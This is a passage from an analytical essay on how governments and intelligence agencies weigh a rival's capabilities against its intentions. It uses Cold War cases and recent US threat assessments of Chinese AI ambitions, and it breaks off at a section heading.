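Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how governments judge rivals' intentions in a 2013 article in *International Security*, "In the Eye of the Beholder", and a 2014 book, *Knowing the Adversary*. She examined British views of Nazi Germany between 1934 and 1939, and the views of the Soviet Union held by the Carter administration and the second-term Reagan administration. She went through more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. For each case she compared changes in the rival's behaviour, forces and military doctrine with changes in what leaders and intelligence services believed about its aims, and looked at the reasons people gave for those beliefs at the time.

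Leaders relied heavily on personal impressions, especially from private meetings, and on events they found vivid. Neville Chamberlain came home from meeting Hitler in 1938 believing he could rely on Hitler's word. Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev over several summits. Advisers with the same information often disagreed because they gave weight to events that fitted what they already thought. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, saw Soviet intervention in the Horn of Africa as part of a hostile pattern, while Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, did not. Carter's view shifted sharply only after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

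The intelligence services inferred a rival's aims mainly from the size and type of its military forces, because that was where they had collectors and expertise. Soviet forces were still large in the 1980s, so the services were slower to conclude that Soviet aims had changed than Reagan, who relied on personal impressions. Neither approach was reliably better, since personal impressions served Reagan rather well but misled Chamberlain.

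Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, and all three concern rivals whose armies were the obvious thing to watch. Officials may also write down the reasons they can most easily defend, such as missile counts, rather than their hunches. But if she is even roughly right, analysts do not judge intention and capability separately, as Singer's formula assumes they do. Suppose an agency has no independent evidence of intent and sets its intent score equal to its capability score. When the rival's capability doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, perceived threat quadruples from 0.16 to 0.64, although the agency has learned only that the rival has more weapons. An official who plans on "capability and intent" would be counting the same evidence twice.

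For AI, the obvious things to count are chips and data centres, but a large stock of them is compatible with any aim Beijing might have. A small stock could also mislead an agency into concluding that Beijing lacks ambition, when American export controls had kept advanced chips out.

### Chinese AI in two threat assessments

The agencies also publish a legally required annual survey of threats. It is much less detailed than a National Intelligence Estimate and deals mainly with the coming year. The council prepares it with the other agencies, and the director presents it to Congress.

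ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) said that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to "displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030". It said China was pursuing AI for uses including smart cities, mass surveillance, health care, scientific research and weapons, and that the Chinese military probably planned to use language models for deception and fake news.

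A year later, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) called China the most capable competitor in AI and said it was driving adoption at scale at home and abroad, using its talent, data, government money and foreign partnerships. The assessment also kept the 2030 date, stating just before the sentence on adoption that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". Readers of Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) could easily miss this and conclude that analysts now saw a push for diffusion rather than a bid for first place, since the article quoted the 2030 strategy from the older document and only the adoption line from the newer one.

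Neither document mentions AGI or superintelligence. That is weak evidence about Beijing, because both are short, public and concerned mainly with the next twelve months, but it does mean that neither can properly be cited as an official finding that China is or is not racing to AGI. Displacing the United States as the most "influential" AI power could mean selling cheap, good-enough systems to most of the world. Being the "global AI leader" could mean that, building the most capable models, or both, and the agencies did not say which they meant.

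They also dropped "almost certainly" in 2026 and gave no probability for the aim. Perhaps they regarded it as a plain fact, since the Chinese government had named 2030 in a 2017 plan. If so, they accepted and reported a stated intention. Directive 203 asks analysts to explain when a judgement has changed and when it has stayed the same, so a sentence explaining the new wording would have helped.

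Speeches make the record even less clear. Gabbard repeated the 2030 aim in her prepared remarks, which ODNI published as *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026). She left it out of the version she gave to the Senate committee on 18 March, which ODNI published as *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), though she may only have been saving time.

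The agencies wrote much more carefully about Taiwan, separating China's capabilities from its current plans and from what might change those plans. In ODNI's 2026 assessment, they judged that the Chinese military was probably making "steady but uneven" progress on the capabilities it would need to seize the island, much as they had a year earlier. They judged separately that Chinese leaders "do not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and had no fixed timetable for unification. They also listed what Beijing would weigh in deciding whether to use force, including its military's readiness, Taiwanese politics and whether the United States would intervene. The judgement about invasion plans covers only 2027, and the agencies did not state their confidence in it.

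Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, criticised the assessment for hedging on the most likely scenario in a Taiwan crisis and, more generally, for underestimating America's adversaries. They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank in Washington. Their first criticism is fair to raise, because a judgement that China plans no invasion in 2027 is weak evidence about whether it plans a blockade or other coercion. But an analyst who raised the estimate of hostile intent to keep policymakers alert would be taking over the policymakers' job and doing it badly.

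A judgement about intent can also become outdated when the leader it concerns dies. In ODNI's 2025 assessment, the agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003, although the pressure on him to do so had probably grown. The assessment carefully separated what Iran could do from what its leader had decided. Khamenei died in an American and Israeli attack on 28 February 2026, and by March ODNI was watching for signs of what any new leadership would decide.

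### A model estimate of Chinese AGI aims

The Taiwan passage is a better pattern for estimates about AI than the AI passage. An estimate that follows it might look like this, with illustrative judgements in the directive's terms.

| Subject | Judgement | Confidence and basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | China is the strongest competitor to the United States in AI. It will probably remain short of the most advanced chips through 2027. | Moderate. Outsiders can observe chip factories fairly well, but smuggled chips and better training methods are harder to detect. |
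| Present aim: leadership | China's leaders almost certainly want to lead the world in AI by 2030, by some measure. | High. Published plans and spending both point this way. |
| Present aim: AGI | They are unlikely to have approved a national programme to reach AGI before the United States. | Low. Public evidence points to diffusion, but few people would know of a secret programme. |
| Conditional aim | If they came to believe that an American laboratory was close to AGI, they would probably order a large effort to catch up. | Low. They may never have discussed it. |

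"Unlikely" in the third judgement still allows a chance of up to 45 percent, so an official should not take it as reassurance. Better intelligence could make analysts much more confident in that judgement, because a secret national programme would leave traces in budgets and hiring. Spying would help much less with the fourth judgement, which an analyst could improve mainly by studying how Chinese leaders have responded when they fell behind in other technologies, and by asking what those leaders would hear about an American breakthrough and whom they would believe.

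## When did misread intentions lead to surprise?

A judgement that Beijing is unlikely to have a secret AGI programme could be wrong because Chinese leaders have hidden one, or because they later take a risk that outsiders thought they would avoid. Both kinds of error occurred during the Cold War. The Soviet Union hid a biological weapons programme for nearly two decades. China in 1950, the Soviet Union in 1962 and Egypt in 1973 took risks that experienced analysts had considered and dismissed. Outsiders had some evidence of capability in all four cases, so planners who ignored intentions might have done better, though that approach has its own drawbacks.

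### China enters the Korean War

North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. In September General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces, landed behind the invaders at Inchon and routed their army. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff were willing to let him pursue it across the 38th parallel into North Korea, as long as neither China nor the Soviet Union sent major forces or clearly threatened to.

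On 3 October 1950 the Indian ambassador in Beijing reported that the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, had told him China would intervene if American forces entered North Korea. American analysts could also see troops gathering. According to *The Chinese Intervention in Korea, 1950* (Cohen, 1988), MacArthur's intelligence staff put China's regular forces in Manchuria, just across the border, at 116,000 in July, 217,000 in August and at least 415,000 by early November.

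In *Critical Situations in the Far East*, written for President Truman and dated 12 October 1950, the CIA accepted that Chinese troops could intervene effectively in Korea, though not necessarily decisively. But it judged full-scale intervention "not probable in 1950" unless the Soviet Union decided to start a global war. The CIA thought that Beijing feared war with the United States, wanted a seat at the UN, would need Soviet air cover, had missed the best moment to attack, and could get most of the benefits by helping North Korea covertly. *Two Strategic Intelligence Mistakes in Korea, 1950* (Rose, 2001) traces the error to a belief in Washington that Moscow made the decisions for every communist government.

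Stalin was more cautious than Mao. According to Rose, he told Mao on 8 October that he could not provide the supplies and air cover Mao wanted, and the Chinese Politburo decided to go ahead without them on 13 October, the day after the CIA paper. Cohen dates the final decision to 4 October. If Rose's sequence is right, China had not yet made its final decision when the CIA analysts estimated its intentions.

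Chinese units attacked in late October, badly damaged several South Korean regiments and an American one, and then broke off. Brookings' *Catastrophe on the Yalu* describes how Charles Willoughby, MacArthur's intelligence chief, dismissed Chinese prisoners as a few experts or advisers. Peng Dehuai, the Chinese commander, later explained that he had wanted to look weak and lure the Americans deeper. In late November he attacked with 30 divisions, while American charts showed 12. The UN forces retreated some 200 miles and lost Seoul for the second time in the war.

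Misread intentions explain only part of this defeat. In November MacArthur told Washington that China had become "aggressively imperialistic", close to the worst-case view of its intentions, but he advanced anyway because he expected his aircraft to stop any Chinese army. His staff regarded that army as a poorer copy of the North Korean one, which air power had already helped to destroy. A Chinese division had nine light howitzers, compared with 40 artillery pieces in a North Korean division, and lacked the North Koreans' 200 trucks. But Cohen points out that this lack of equipment helped the Chinese. They infiltrated on foot and attacked at night, and because they had no radios below regimental level, American eavesdroppers had little to intercept.

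Planning against capabilities would have meant stopping at the 38th parallel, or well short of the Chinese border. That would have left a communist state in the North, which Washington accepted anyway in the armistice of 1953, after more than two further years of war. But the rule would have helped only a commander who believed the Chinese army was dangerous, because one who accepted MacArthur's low estimate of its capability could have assumed the worst about Beijing's intentions and still marched north.

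Washington could also have avoided the surprise by believing Zhou. People usually apply the maxim to a rival's reassurances, but Zhou had made a threat that turned out to be true.

### Missiles in Cuba

From mid-July 1962, American intelligence agencies watched Soviet ships bring large numbers of weapons and soldiers to Cuba. On 11 September, Moscow announced that it did not need to station its nuclear missiles outside Soviet territory. The CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), Special National Intelligence Estimate (SNIE) 85-3-62, appeared eight days later.

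The drafters judged that the Soviet Union mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. They recognised that medium-range missiles or a submarine base in Cuba would give Moscow a considerable military advantage, and they thought the base was more likely. But they judged either to be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date", because it would carry a much greater risk of conflict with the United States than Soviet leaders had so far accepted. They had considered both the capability and a motive for using it, but ruled the missiles out because of the risk. The missiles were already arriving, and an American U-2 spy plane photographed them on 14 October.

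On 19 September 1962, a US intelligence estimate judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put strategic missiles in Cuba. The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* calls it one of the greatest blunders in American intelligence estimating. Kent ran the office that produced it, and his defence, *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), begins with the evidence. The CIA's inspector general later reviewed more than a thousand reports from people in Cuba and found eight that could be related to strategic missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have made everyone stop and reconsider, but none had arrived by 19 September, and aerial photographs had repeatedly shown that ground observers were wrong. The analysts therefore had to reason from Soviet behaviour in earlier crises, which had been cautious, and from American anger about Cuba, which they assumed Moscow understood.

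Kent also argued that events had partly vindicated this reasoning, since the Americans reacted as strongly as the analysts had expected and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, withdrew the missiles. On this view, the analysts had judged the danger correctly and Khrushchev had misjudged it. Kent wrote that the analysts "could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake".

This is a decent defence of the analysts' competence but not of their forecast. Officials needed to know what Khrushchev would do, which depended on how risky the plan looked to him. Smith (2007) argues in *The Perils of Analysis* that nobody tested the assumption that Moscow understood American feelings about Cuba. He adds that Khrushchev expected the missiles, once operational, to deter the United States from acting when it found them. The drafters had concluded that the Soviets wanted to deter an invasion, but Kent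 admitted that they had not followed this argument as far as nuclear missiles, which are a strong deterrent.

Khrushchev's decision was also not obviously a mistake. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and agreed secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kent did not mention the Turkish concession, which was still secret in 1964. The crisis was extremely dangerous and it humiliated Khrushchev, but Castro's government survived.

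Kent made a better argument against planning only on capabilities. An analyst who predicts all the worst things an adversary could do will never be blamed for missing a danger, but his readers will either stop listening or panic into a drastically wrong decision. A government planning only on Soviet capabilities in September 1962 might well have blockaded or invaded Cuba. By October the Soviet forces there also had short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not know about, so an invasion could easily have started the war it was supposed to prevent.

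A much easier precaution was to take more photographs. Kennedy's intelligence advisory board reported on the failure in February 1963, in a document the CIA later published. The board found that officials had suspended U-2 flights over Cuba for several days after Taiwan lost one of the planes over China on 8 September. The secretary of state then objected to a long flight that would combine passes over Cuba with a sweep around its coast, so the CIA split it into four shorter ones. The CIA's practice was also not to fly when cloud cover exceeded 25 percent. The next successful mission was on 26 September. The board also found that the estimate's drafters had written in its discussion section that the missile possibility deserved careful examination, but had left this out of the conclusions, which busy readers were most likely to see.

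John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with his own analysts throughout. He reasoned that the new anti-aircraft missiles made little sense unless they were protecting something more valuable. On 5 October, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*, he called medium-range missiles in Cuba more a "probability" than a "possibility". Even an official who thought McCone was probably wrong could have supported more reconnaissance flights. If the analysts had put the chance of missiles at 5 percent, that would have been a good reason to fly every clear day, though not to invade.

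### Egypt crosses the Suez Canal

In 1973 Israel held the Sinai peninsula, which it had captured from Egypt in 1967, and its front line ran along the Suez Canal. Most of its soldiers were reservists. Israeli plans assumed intelligence would provide at least 48 hours' warning, long enough to call them up.

Israeli military intelligence relied on a theory its officers called the Concept, which held that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range bombers that could strike Israeli airfields and missiles that could threaten Israeli cities. It also held that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Ashraf Marwan, a son-in-law of the former Egyptian president Nasser, had given Israel documents showing that Egyptian leaders did think this way. But in October 1972 President Anwar Sadat told his generals that Egypt would fight with the weapons it had, and dismissed the war minister, who had objected.

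Sadat could do without the bombers because he had reduced his aim to crossing the canal, holding a strip a few miles deep under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles, and forcing the superpowers to restart negotiations. He did not expect to reconquer Sinai. Israeli intelligence had inferred his intentions from a gap in his capabilities, a habit much like the one Yarhi-Milo found in intelligence services elsewhere. The inference was sound for a large war but not for a small one. The argument that China will not pursue advanced AI because it lacks enough advanced chips could fail in the same way, since the shortage may rule out only a more ambitious version of that aim.

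In the first days of October, Egyptian divisions massed openly along the canal under cover of an exercise. King Hussein of Jordan had already warned the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, and the families of Soviet advisers began leaving Egypt and Syria on 4 October. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, still thought war unlikely on 5 October. Early the next morning, Israeli leaders learned from Marwan that the attack would come that day, which left them about ten hours instead of 48. More than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, blamed military intelligence for clinging to the Concept and recommended that more than one agency assess the risk of war.

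Israel could have avoided surprise by mobilising in response to every Egyptian build-up, but by the usual count Egypt called up and released reservists more than twenty times in 1973 before the attack. A full Israeli mobilisation took roughly a tenth of the population away from ordinary life. David Elazar, the chief of staff, had ordered a partial one that spring against Zeira's advice. It lasted into August and cost millions of dollars, and no attack came. This made Elazar's decision look extravagant and Zeira's advice look wise, so another call-up was harder to justify in the autumn.

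Suppose again that a country loses 1 by preparing and 50 by being caught unprepared. If one alarm in twenty is real, answering all twenty loses it 20, which is well worth it to avoid losing 50. But Egypt decided how many alarms there were. If it had staged a hundred, Israel would have lost 100 by answering them all, twice the loss it was trying to avoid. Egypt could raise an alarm just by training its large standing army, so each alarm was a far smaller burden on Egypt than on Israel.

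Some apparent false alarms may also have been successes. Historians disagree about whether Sadat seriously considered attacking in May 1973. If he did, and Israel's readiness helped deter him, then Elazar's mobilisation helped prevent a war even though it looked like a waste of money.

Israel did better where it responded partially. In the days before the war, its commanders roughly doubled the number of tanks on the Golan Heights, facing Syria, by moving units already on active service. Those tanks helped hold the Golan until reservists arrived.

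### A promise that was false

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it on the first day and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, largely through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. The Soviet Union broke its promise for some twenty years, far longer than the month or so it took the Americans to expose Khrushchev's false announcement about missiles.

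Western governments were suspicious but had little proof. American satellites photographed plants that did not seem suited to their supposed purposes. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Reagan administration publicly accused Moscow of breaking the convention, but several prominent American scientists found the meat explanation plausible. Outsiders who assumed that Moscow was complying generally reasoned that the weapons had little military value, since the United States had just given up its own.

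In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described a programme much larger than Western analysts had imagined. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Two years later Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been among those inclined to accept the Soviet account, co-wrote a study in *Science* showing that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had lived or worked in a narrow band downwind of a military facility.

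The case supports Rosato on stated intentions, but it counts against the view that capabilities are easier to observe. Equipment that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, so counting fermenters would not have shown whether they belonged to a weapons programme or a pharmaceutical industry. A government could similarly hide the spending and hiring for a secret AI programme inside a commercial company that recruits thousands of engineers anyway.

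An American government that ignored the Soviet promise and planned on Soviet capability would have assumed from the start that Moscow had biological weapons. The consequences would have depended on how it responded. Building its own would have destroyed the treaty and gained the United States little. President Nixon had renounced them in 1969, more than two years before Moscow signed anything, partly because he thought nuclear weapons would deter a biological attack. Because his decision didn't depend on Soviet honesty, the lie damaged American security less than it might have. Washington could instead have spent more on vaccines and detectors, which would also have been useful against natural epidemics.

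Soviet officials also misread their rival. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their biological weapons programme too, until he toured their sites in 1991 and found nothing. The Americans had kept their promise, but those who ran the Soviet programme treated it as a lie, much as the maxim advises, and the result was an illegal industry and the deaths in Sverdlovsk.

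### The estimates that proved right

These four cases are famous because somebody misread a rival's intentions. Smith notes that the CIA requires new analysts to study historical events that changed how the agency works, including the Cuban crisis. Estimates that proved right seldom lead to inquiries or books, so a reader who learns about judgements of intent from the disasters will underestimate how reliable such judgements are.

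The CIA paper of October 1950 allows a small correction, because it covered several possible attacks besides the Chinese one in Korea.

| Possible move in 1950 | Capability, as the CIA judged it | Judgement of intent | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China intervenes fully in Korea | Effective but not necessarily decisive | Not probable | China attacked with 30 divisions |
| The Soviet Union intervenes in Korea | Overwhelming, virtually without warning | Only if Moscow wanted a global war | No open intervention, though Soviet pilots fought secretly |
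| China invades Formosa (Taiwan) | About 200,000 troops, but success improbable against American forces | Would not attempt it | No invasion |
| China invades Indochina | 100,000 troops with little warning, and 150,000 more within ten days | Improbable, but more aid to the Viet Minh was highly probable | No invasion, and more aid |

Three of the four judgements were broadly right, although the Formosa one is weak evidence because an American fleet stood in the way. The best example is Indochina, where the CIA thought that a Chinese invasion would quickly take nearly all of Vietnam from the French, except the far south. Analysts correctly judged from Beijing's interests that it would not invade. They reasoned that the Viet Minh, the Vietnamese communists, were winning anyway and that China could help them without the risks of an invasion. If Washington had planned against Chinese capability,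 it would have had to find an army for Indochina in the same autumn that it was short of men in Korea.

A planner who ranked these dangers by capability would also have put the Soviet army first and Chinese intervention in Korea well below it, even though China attacked and the Soviet army did not.

Analysts who reasoned from Soviet intentions were wrong about Cuba in September 1962 but right in late November, when sources on the island claimed that the Soviets had hidden some of the missiles instead of removing them. The CIA reconstructed the deliveries from thirteen voyages by seven ships with hatches large enough for missiles. It could account for at least 36 missiles, which was consistent with the Soviet claim of 42, but it could not rule out a few more. The analysts doubted that the Soviets would want to hide any, because discovery would cause a second crisis in which Moscow's position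 would be worse than before.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often judgements of a rival's intentions are right. Kent claimed that formal estimates had correctly predicted other governments' behaviour in hundreds of cases, but he ran the office that wrote them. Estimates are also hard to score. *On the Accuracy*, an article in the CIA's in-house journal, asks how far above 500 the actual number of missiles would have to be before an estimate of 500 was wrong. Estimates of intent are even harder to score, because an event judged "not probable" can happen without proving the estimate wrong, and a rival that never attacked may have been peaceful, deterred or waiting.

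## When did planning against capabilities go wrong?

Once American analysts could count Soviet bombers and missiles, they found that their 1950s forecasts had been much too high, sometimes by a factor of more than thirty. Officials who refused to plan around Soviet intentions had relied on those forecasts.

### The bomber gap

At a Moscow air display in 1955, the Soviet air force seemed to fly at least 20 of its new Bison heavy bombers, which looked comparable to the American B-52. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the Soviets had probably flown the same ten past the reviewing stand in different formations. Western analysts assumed that other Bisons were under repair, so they estimated that the Soviets had as many as 40.

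In March 1956 American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 400 Bison and 300 Bear heavy bombers by mid-1959. It built fewer than 100 Bisons, and kept about 100 Bears in service during the Cold War. The agencies called their figures "gross capabilities", but admitted that the evidence was fragmentary and that they had also relied on judgements of what Soviet leaders would consider necessary. They assumed those leaders would put a substantial effort into long-range bombers. They also warned that Moscow might concentrate on missiles instead, which it did.

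Evidence against the forecast arrived within months. In July 1956, U-2s photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons, according to a history of the flights reprinted on a museum's web page, *Metz, France*. Official estimates were slower to fall. John Eisenhower, the president's son and aide, noted in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* that in 1957 the agencies still expected 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers in 1959, and that a year later they expected 100 to 150.

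Meanwhile, Congress had added about $900 million to the Air Force's budget, against President Eisenhower's wishes. The air show was only one reason. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), advocates of air power had been warning of a bomber gap since 1948, though their campaign accelerated after the show. The United States built nearly 750 B-52s, and some are still flying, so the money was not entirely wasted.

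### The missile gap

A rival can lie about its capabilities as well as its intentions. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and in October it launched the first satellite, Sputnik. That December the American agencies thought the Soviet missile programme might be on a "crash" basis. In February 1959 Khrushchev claimed that his factories were mass-producing the missiles, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), the CIA's internal history.

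The analysts noticed that the Soviets were testing slowly. A panel of outside experts had expected 20 to 30 launches between November 1958 and July 1959, but the Soviets conducted 15. The panel concluded that the pace was "deliberate", and the agencies dropped the idea of a crash programme. The agencies' forecasts were still far too high, as Parkinson and Potter's figures show. The table counts launchers because a missile could not be fired without one.

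| Date | Forecast, winter 1959–60 | Air Force forecast, winter 1959–60 | Estimate of September 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (at time of writing) | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | No figure | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | 91 |

Politicians argued openly about whether to plan on capability or intent. In January 1960 Thomas Gates, the secretary of defence, told Congress that there was no missile gap, because analysts were now considering what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. A week later Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded that the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, explain the change. Johnson was defending the maxim of planning against capabilities, but that was the worse of the two methods. Under it, Gates's predecessor had told Congress in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles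 as the United States.

Neither measure would have worked well, because nobody had found the missiles. By April 1960 the agencies had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only the test range. American contractors' experience suggested that a force of 500 missiles would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers, who would have been very hard to hide. The lack of evidence baffled CIA analysts, but Air Force officers said it showed that the United States was not looking hard enough.

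Finding nothing should have lowered the Air Force's estimate, even though it had some reason to discount the searches. U-2s had photographed only part of the country, and one suspected site, Plesetsk, later proved to be real. Suppose an analyst thought a large programme and a small one equally likely, and that the searches so far had a 75 percent chance of finding a large one and no chance of finding a small one. After the searches found nothing, she should put the chance of a large programme at 20 percent. The Air Force instead raised its forecast for mid-1963 from 640 launchers to 700.

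Better evidence arrived quickly once American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for the CIA and the British, reported in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. By September the agencies had cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces this estimate, NIE 11-8/1-61. The drafters thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design. The Air Force dissented again and forecast about 250 launchers for mid-1963, but the true number was 91.

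In an annex on its methods, the CIA (1961) explained that it could estimate bombers mainly from production and known units, but that for missiles it relied much more on indirect evidence and ideas about Soviet military thinking. In June 1961, the State Department's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, sensibly suggested that the agencies print both the largest force the Soviets could have and the force they probably had, so that readers could see how much of any forecast was an assumption about intent.

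### What the United States built

President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, sped up the Polaris submarine and Minuteman missile programmes in early 1961, before estimates of Soviet missile numbers had settled. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minutemen, 54 larger Titan missiles and 41 submarines carrying 656 missiles. The military writer Gresham describes the head of Strategic Air Command pressing for 10,000 missiles, ten times the number of Minutemen the country eventually built.

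Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defence, explained the American missile buildup in a speech in San Francisco in September 1967. In 1961, he said, the Soviet Union had very few intercontinental missiles but had the technology and industry to build many more. He had no evidence that it planned to, but he thought a planner had to prepare for the worst plausible case. He said that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal. He thought the Soviets were building up partly in response, the spiral that Jervis called the security dilemma.

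McNamara could have relied more on warning time. American intelligence estimated in September 1961 that the Soviets could add 100 or even 150 launchers a year from about 1963, but would first have to begin a major construction programme, which it would probably detect. Kennedy had asked Congress for money to double Minuteman production capacity. McNamara could have ordered fewer missiles, kept the factories ready and watched for Soviet construction. This looked riskier in 1961 than it does now, because reconnaissance satellites were new and might have failed. By late 1964, when McNamara fixed the Minuteman force at 1,000, the satellites had been working for four years. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963) had also projected only 250 to 350 Soviet launchers by mid-1965.

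The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) is lenient toward the agency. It says the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it, and it blames the shock of Soviet tests and space flights. That is probably fair as an account of public opinion, but officials had to decide how many missiles to build, and they could not have gotten that number from the public's alarm.

### Errors in the other direction

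By 1969 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental launchers, and McNamara's number looked less extravagant. In two 1974 *Foreign Policy* articles, "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" and "Rivals, but No 'Race'", the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked the belief that Washington habitually exaggerated the Soviet threat. He compared the forecasts that defence secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with the forces the Soviets later deployed. Even the high end of the forecast range reached the true number in only 9 of 51 cases. He also argued that American spending on strategic weapons had fallen for much of the period, so exaggerated fears could hardly have been driving an arms race.

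Critics replied that his series left out the largest overestimates because it began just after the missile gap, and that he had counted only missiles and bombers. Americans had also expected the Soviets to build a nationwide missile defence, which they never did. The United States developed missiles that each carried several warheads for separate targets, partly to overwhelm this expected defence. The Soviets copied the idea and put more warheads on bigger missiles. Overestimating Soviet defences had therefore helped create a real Soviet capability, and by the mid-1970s American officials feared that it could destroy the Minutemen in their silos.

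Wohlstetter's numbers are still strong evidence that errors ran both ways, and they help the case for planning against capabilities. Analysts in the mid-1960s misjudged what Moscow wanted rather than what it could build, so a planner who ignored intentions would have been closer to the truth about 1970 than one who trusted the estimates. He would have been much further from the truth about 1961, however. The underestimates did little immediate military harm because the United States had already overbuilt, but they damaged the CIA's reputation.

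### Team B

In 1975 President Ford's board of outside intelligence advisers, convinced that the agencies were underrating Soviet progress, proposed that outsiders analyse the same secret evidence. CIA director William Colby resisted, but his successor, George Bush, agreed, and three panels began work in 1976. Two studied technical questions. The third, which people usually mean by "Team B", studied Soviet objectives under Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia.

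Pipes's panel had at most twelve weeks to decide whether there was a good case that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the official estimates held. Its report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), says the organisers picked members known to take a more sombre view than the agencies.

The panel mainly complained that satellites and listening posts produced evidence about weapons, so analysts studied what the Soviets had and neglected why they had it. But an analyst cannot interpret a missile count without some idea of what the missiles are for. According to the panel, the CIA's drafters had unknowingly filled this gap by assuming that Soviet leaders thought like Americans, and so wanted a secure deterrent and more money for consumers. The panel called this "mirror-imaging". The criticism was good and probably explains some of the underestimates that Wohlstetter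 had found. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) argues that American assessments of adversaries still suffer from mirror-imaging.

Pipes and his colleagues then assumed the opposite, that the Soviets were unwaveringly committed to world domination, and this assumption affected how they read the evidence on weapons.

| Team B's judgement in 1976 | Later evidence |
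|---|---|
| The Soviets would probably have built perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | They had about 235 |
| They might already have deployed a way of finding submarines without using sound | Nobody has found such a system |
| They had a large and expanding economy, and civilian needs barely limited military spending | Growth slowed, and in 1983 the CIA reported that weapons purchases had been roughly flat since 1976 |

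The Backfire forecast was partly unlucky, because in 1979 Brezhnev assured the United States that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 of the bombers a year. But the panel had doubted that arms control would restrain Moscow much. The submarine judgement is harder to excuse. The panel knew of heavy Soviet research but had no evidence of a working system. It found this difficult to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Air Force officers had used the same reasoning in 1960 to explain why nobody could find the Soviet missiles.

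The panel also made too much of a real discovery. The agencies had just concluded that the Soviet military budget was about twice as large as they had thought. Most of the increase came from higher estimates of what each weapon cost to make, so the Soviets did not have twice as many weapons. The higher costs meant that Soviet leaders were willing to make larger sacrifices, as the panel said. But they also meant that Soviet industry was less efficient, which was a reason to expect the Soviets to have trouble later.

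Garthoff, who reviewed the CIA's Soviet estimates, concluded that virtually all of Team B's criticisms had proved wrong (quoted in the online article *Team B*). That verdict is a little harsh on the complaint about mirror-imaging. In the mid-1990s the BDM Corporation interviewed former Soviet officers and officials for the Pentagon and concluded that American analysts had tended to overestimate Soviet aggressiveness. The interviewees had reason to present themselves as cautious, but their accounts do not fit Team B's picture of the Soviets very well.

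The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978) considered the technical panels' exchanges with the CIA rewarding, but judged that the choice of members had predetermined the conclusions about Soviet objectives. Senator Gary Hart added that worst-case analysis had value but should not be the main basis for a national estimate, because the president also needed to know what was likely to happen.

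It is hard to say how much harm Team B's errors did. *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, written ten years later, presents the episode as part of American strategy's move away from mutual deterrence, while *Team B: The trillion dollar experiment* examines whether the panel contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. It may have, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan would have pushed spending up anyway. The errors could have been at least partly corrected in 1976 by a more mixed panel, which would have included somebody to ask what evidence would have shown that the Soviets could *not* find submarines.

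### Moscow's fear of a surprise attack

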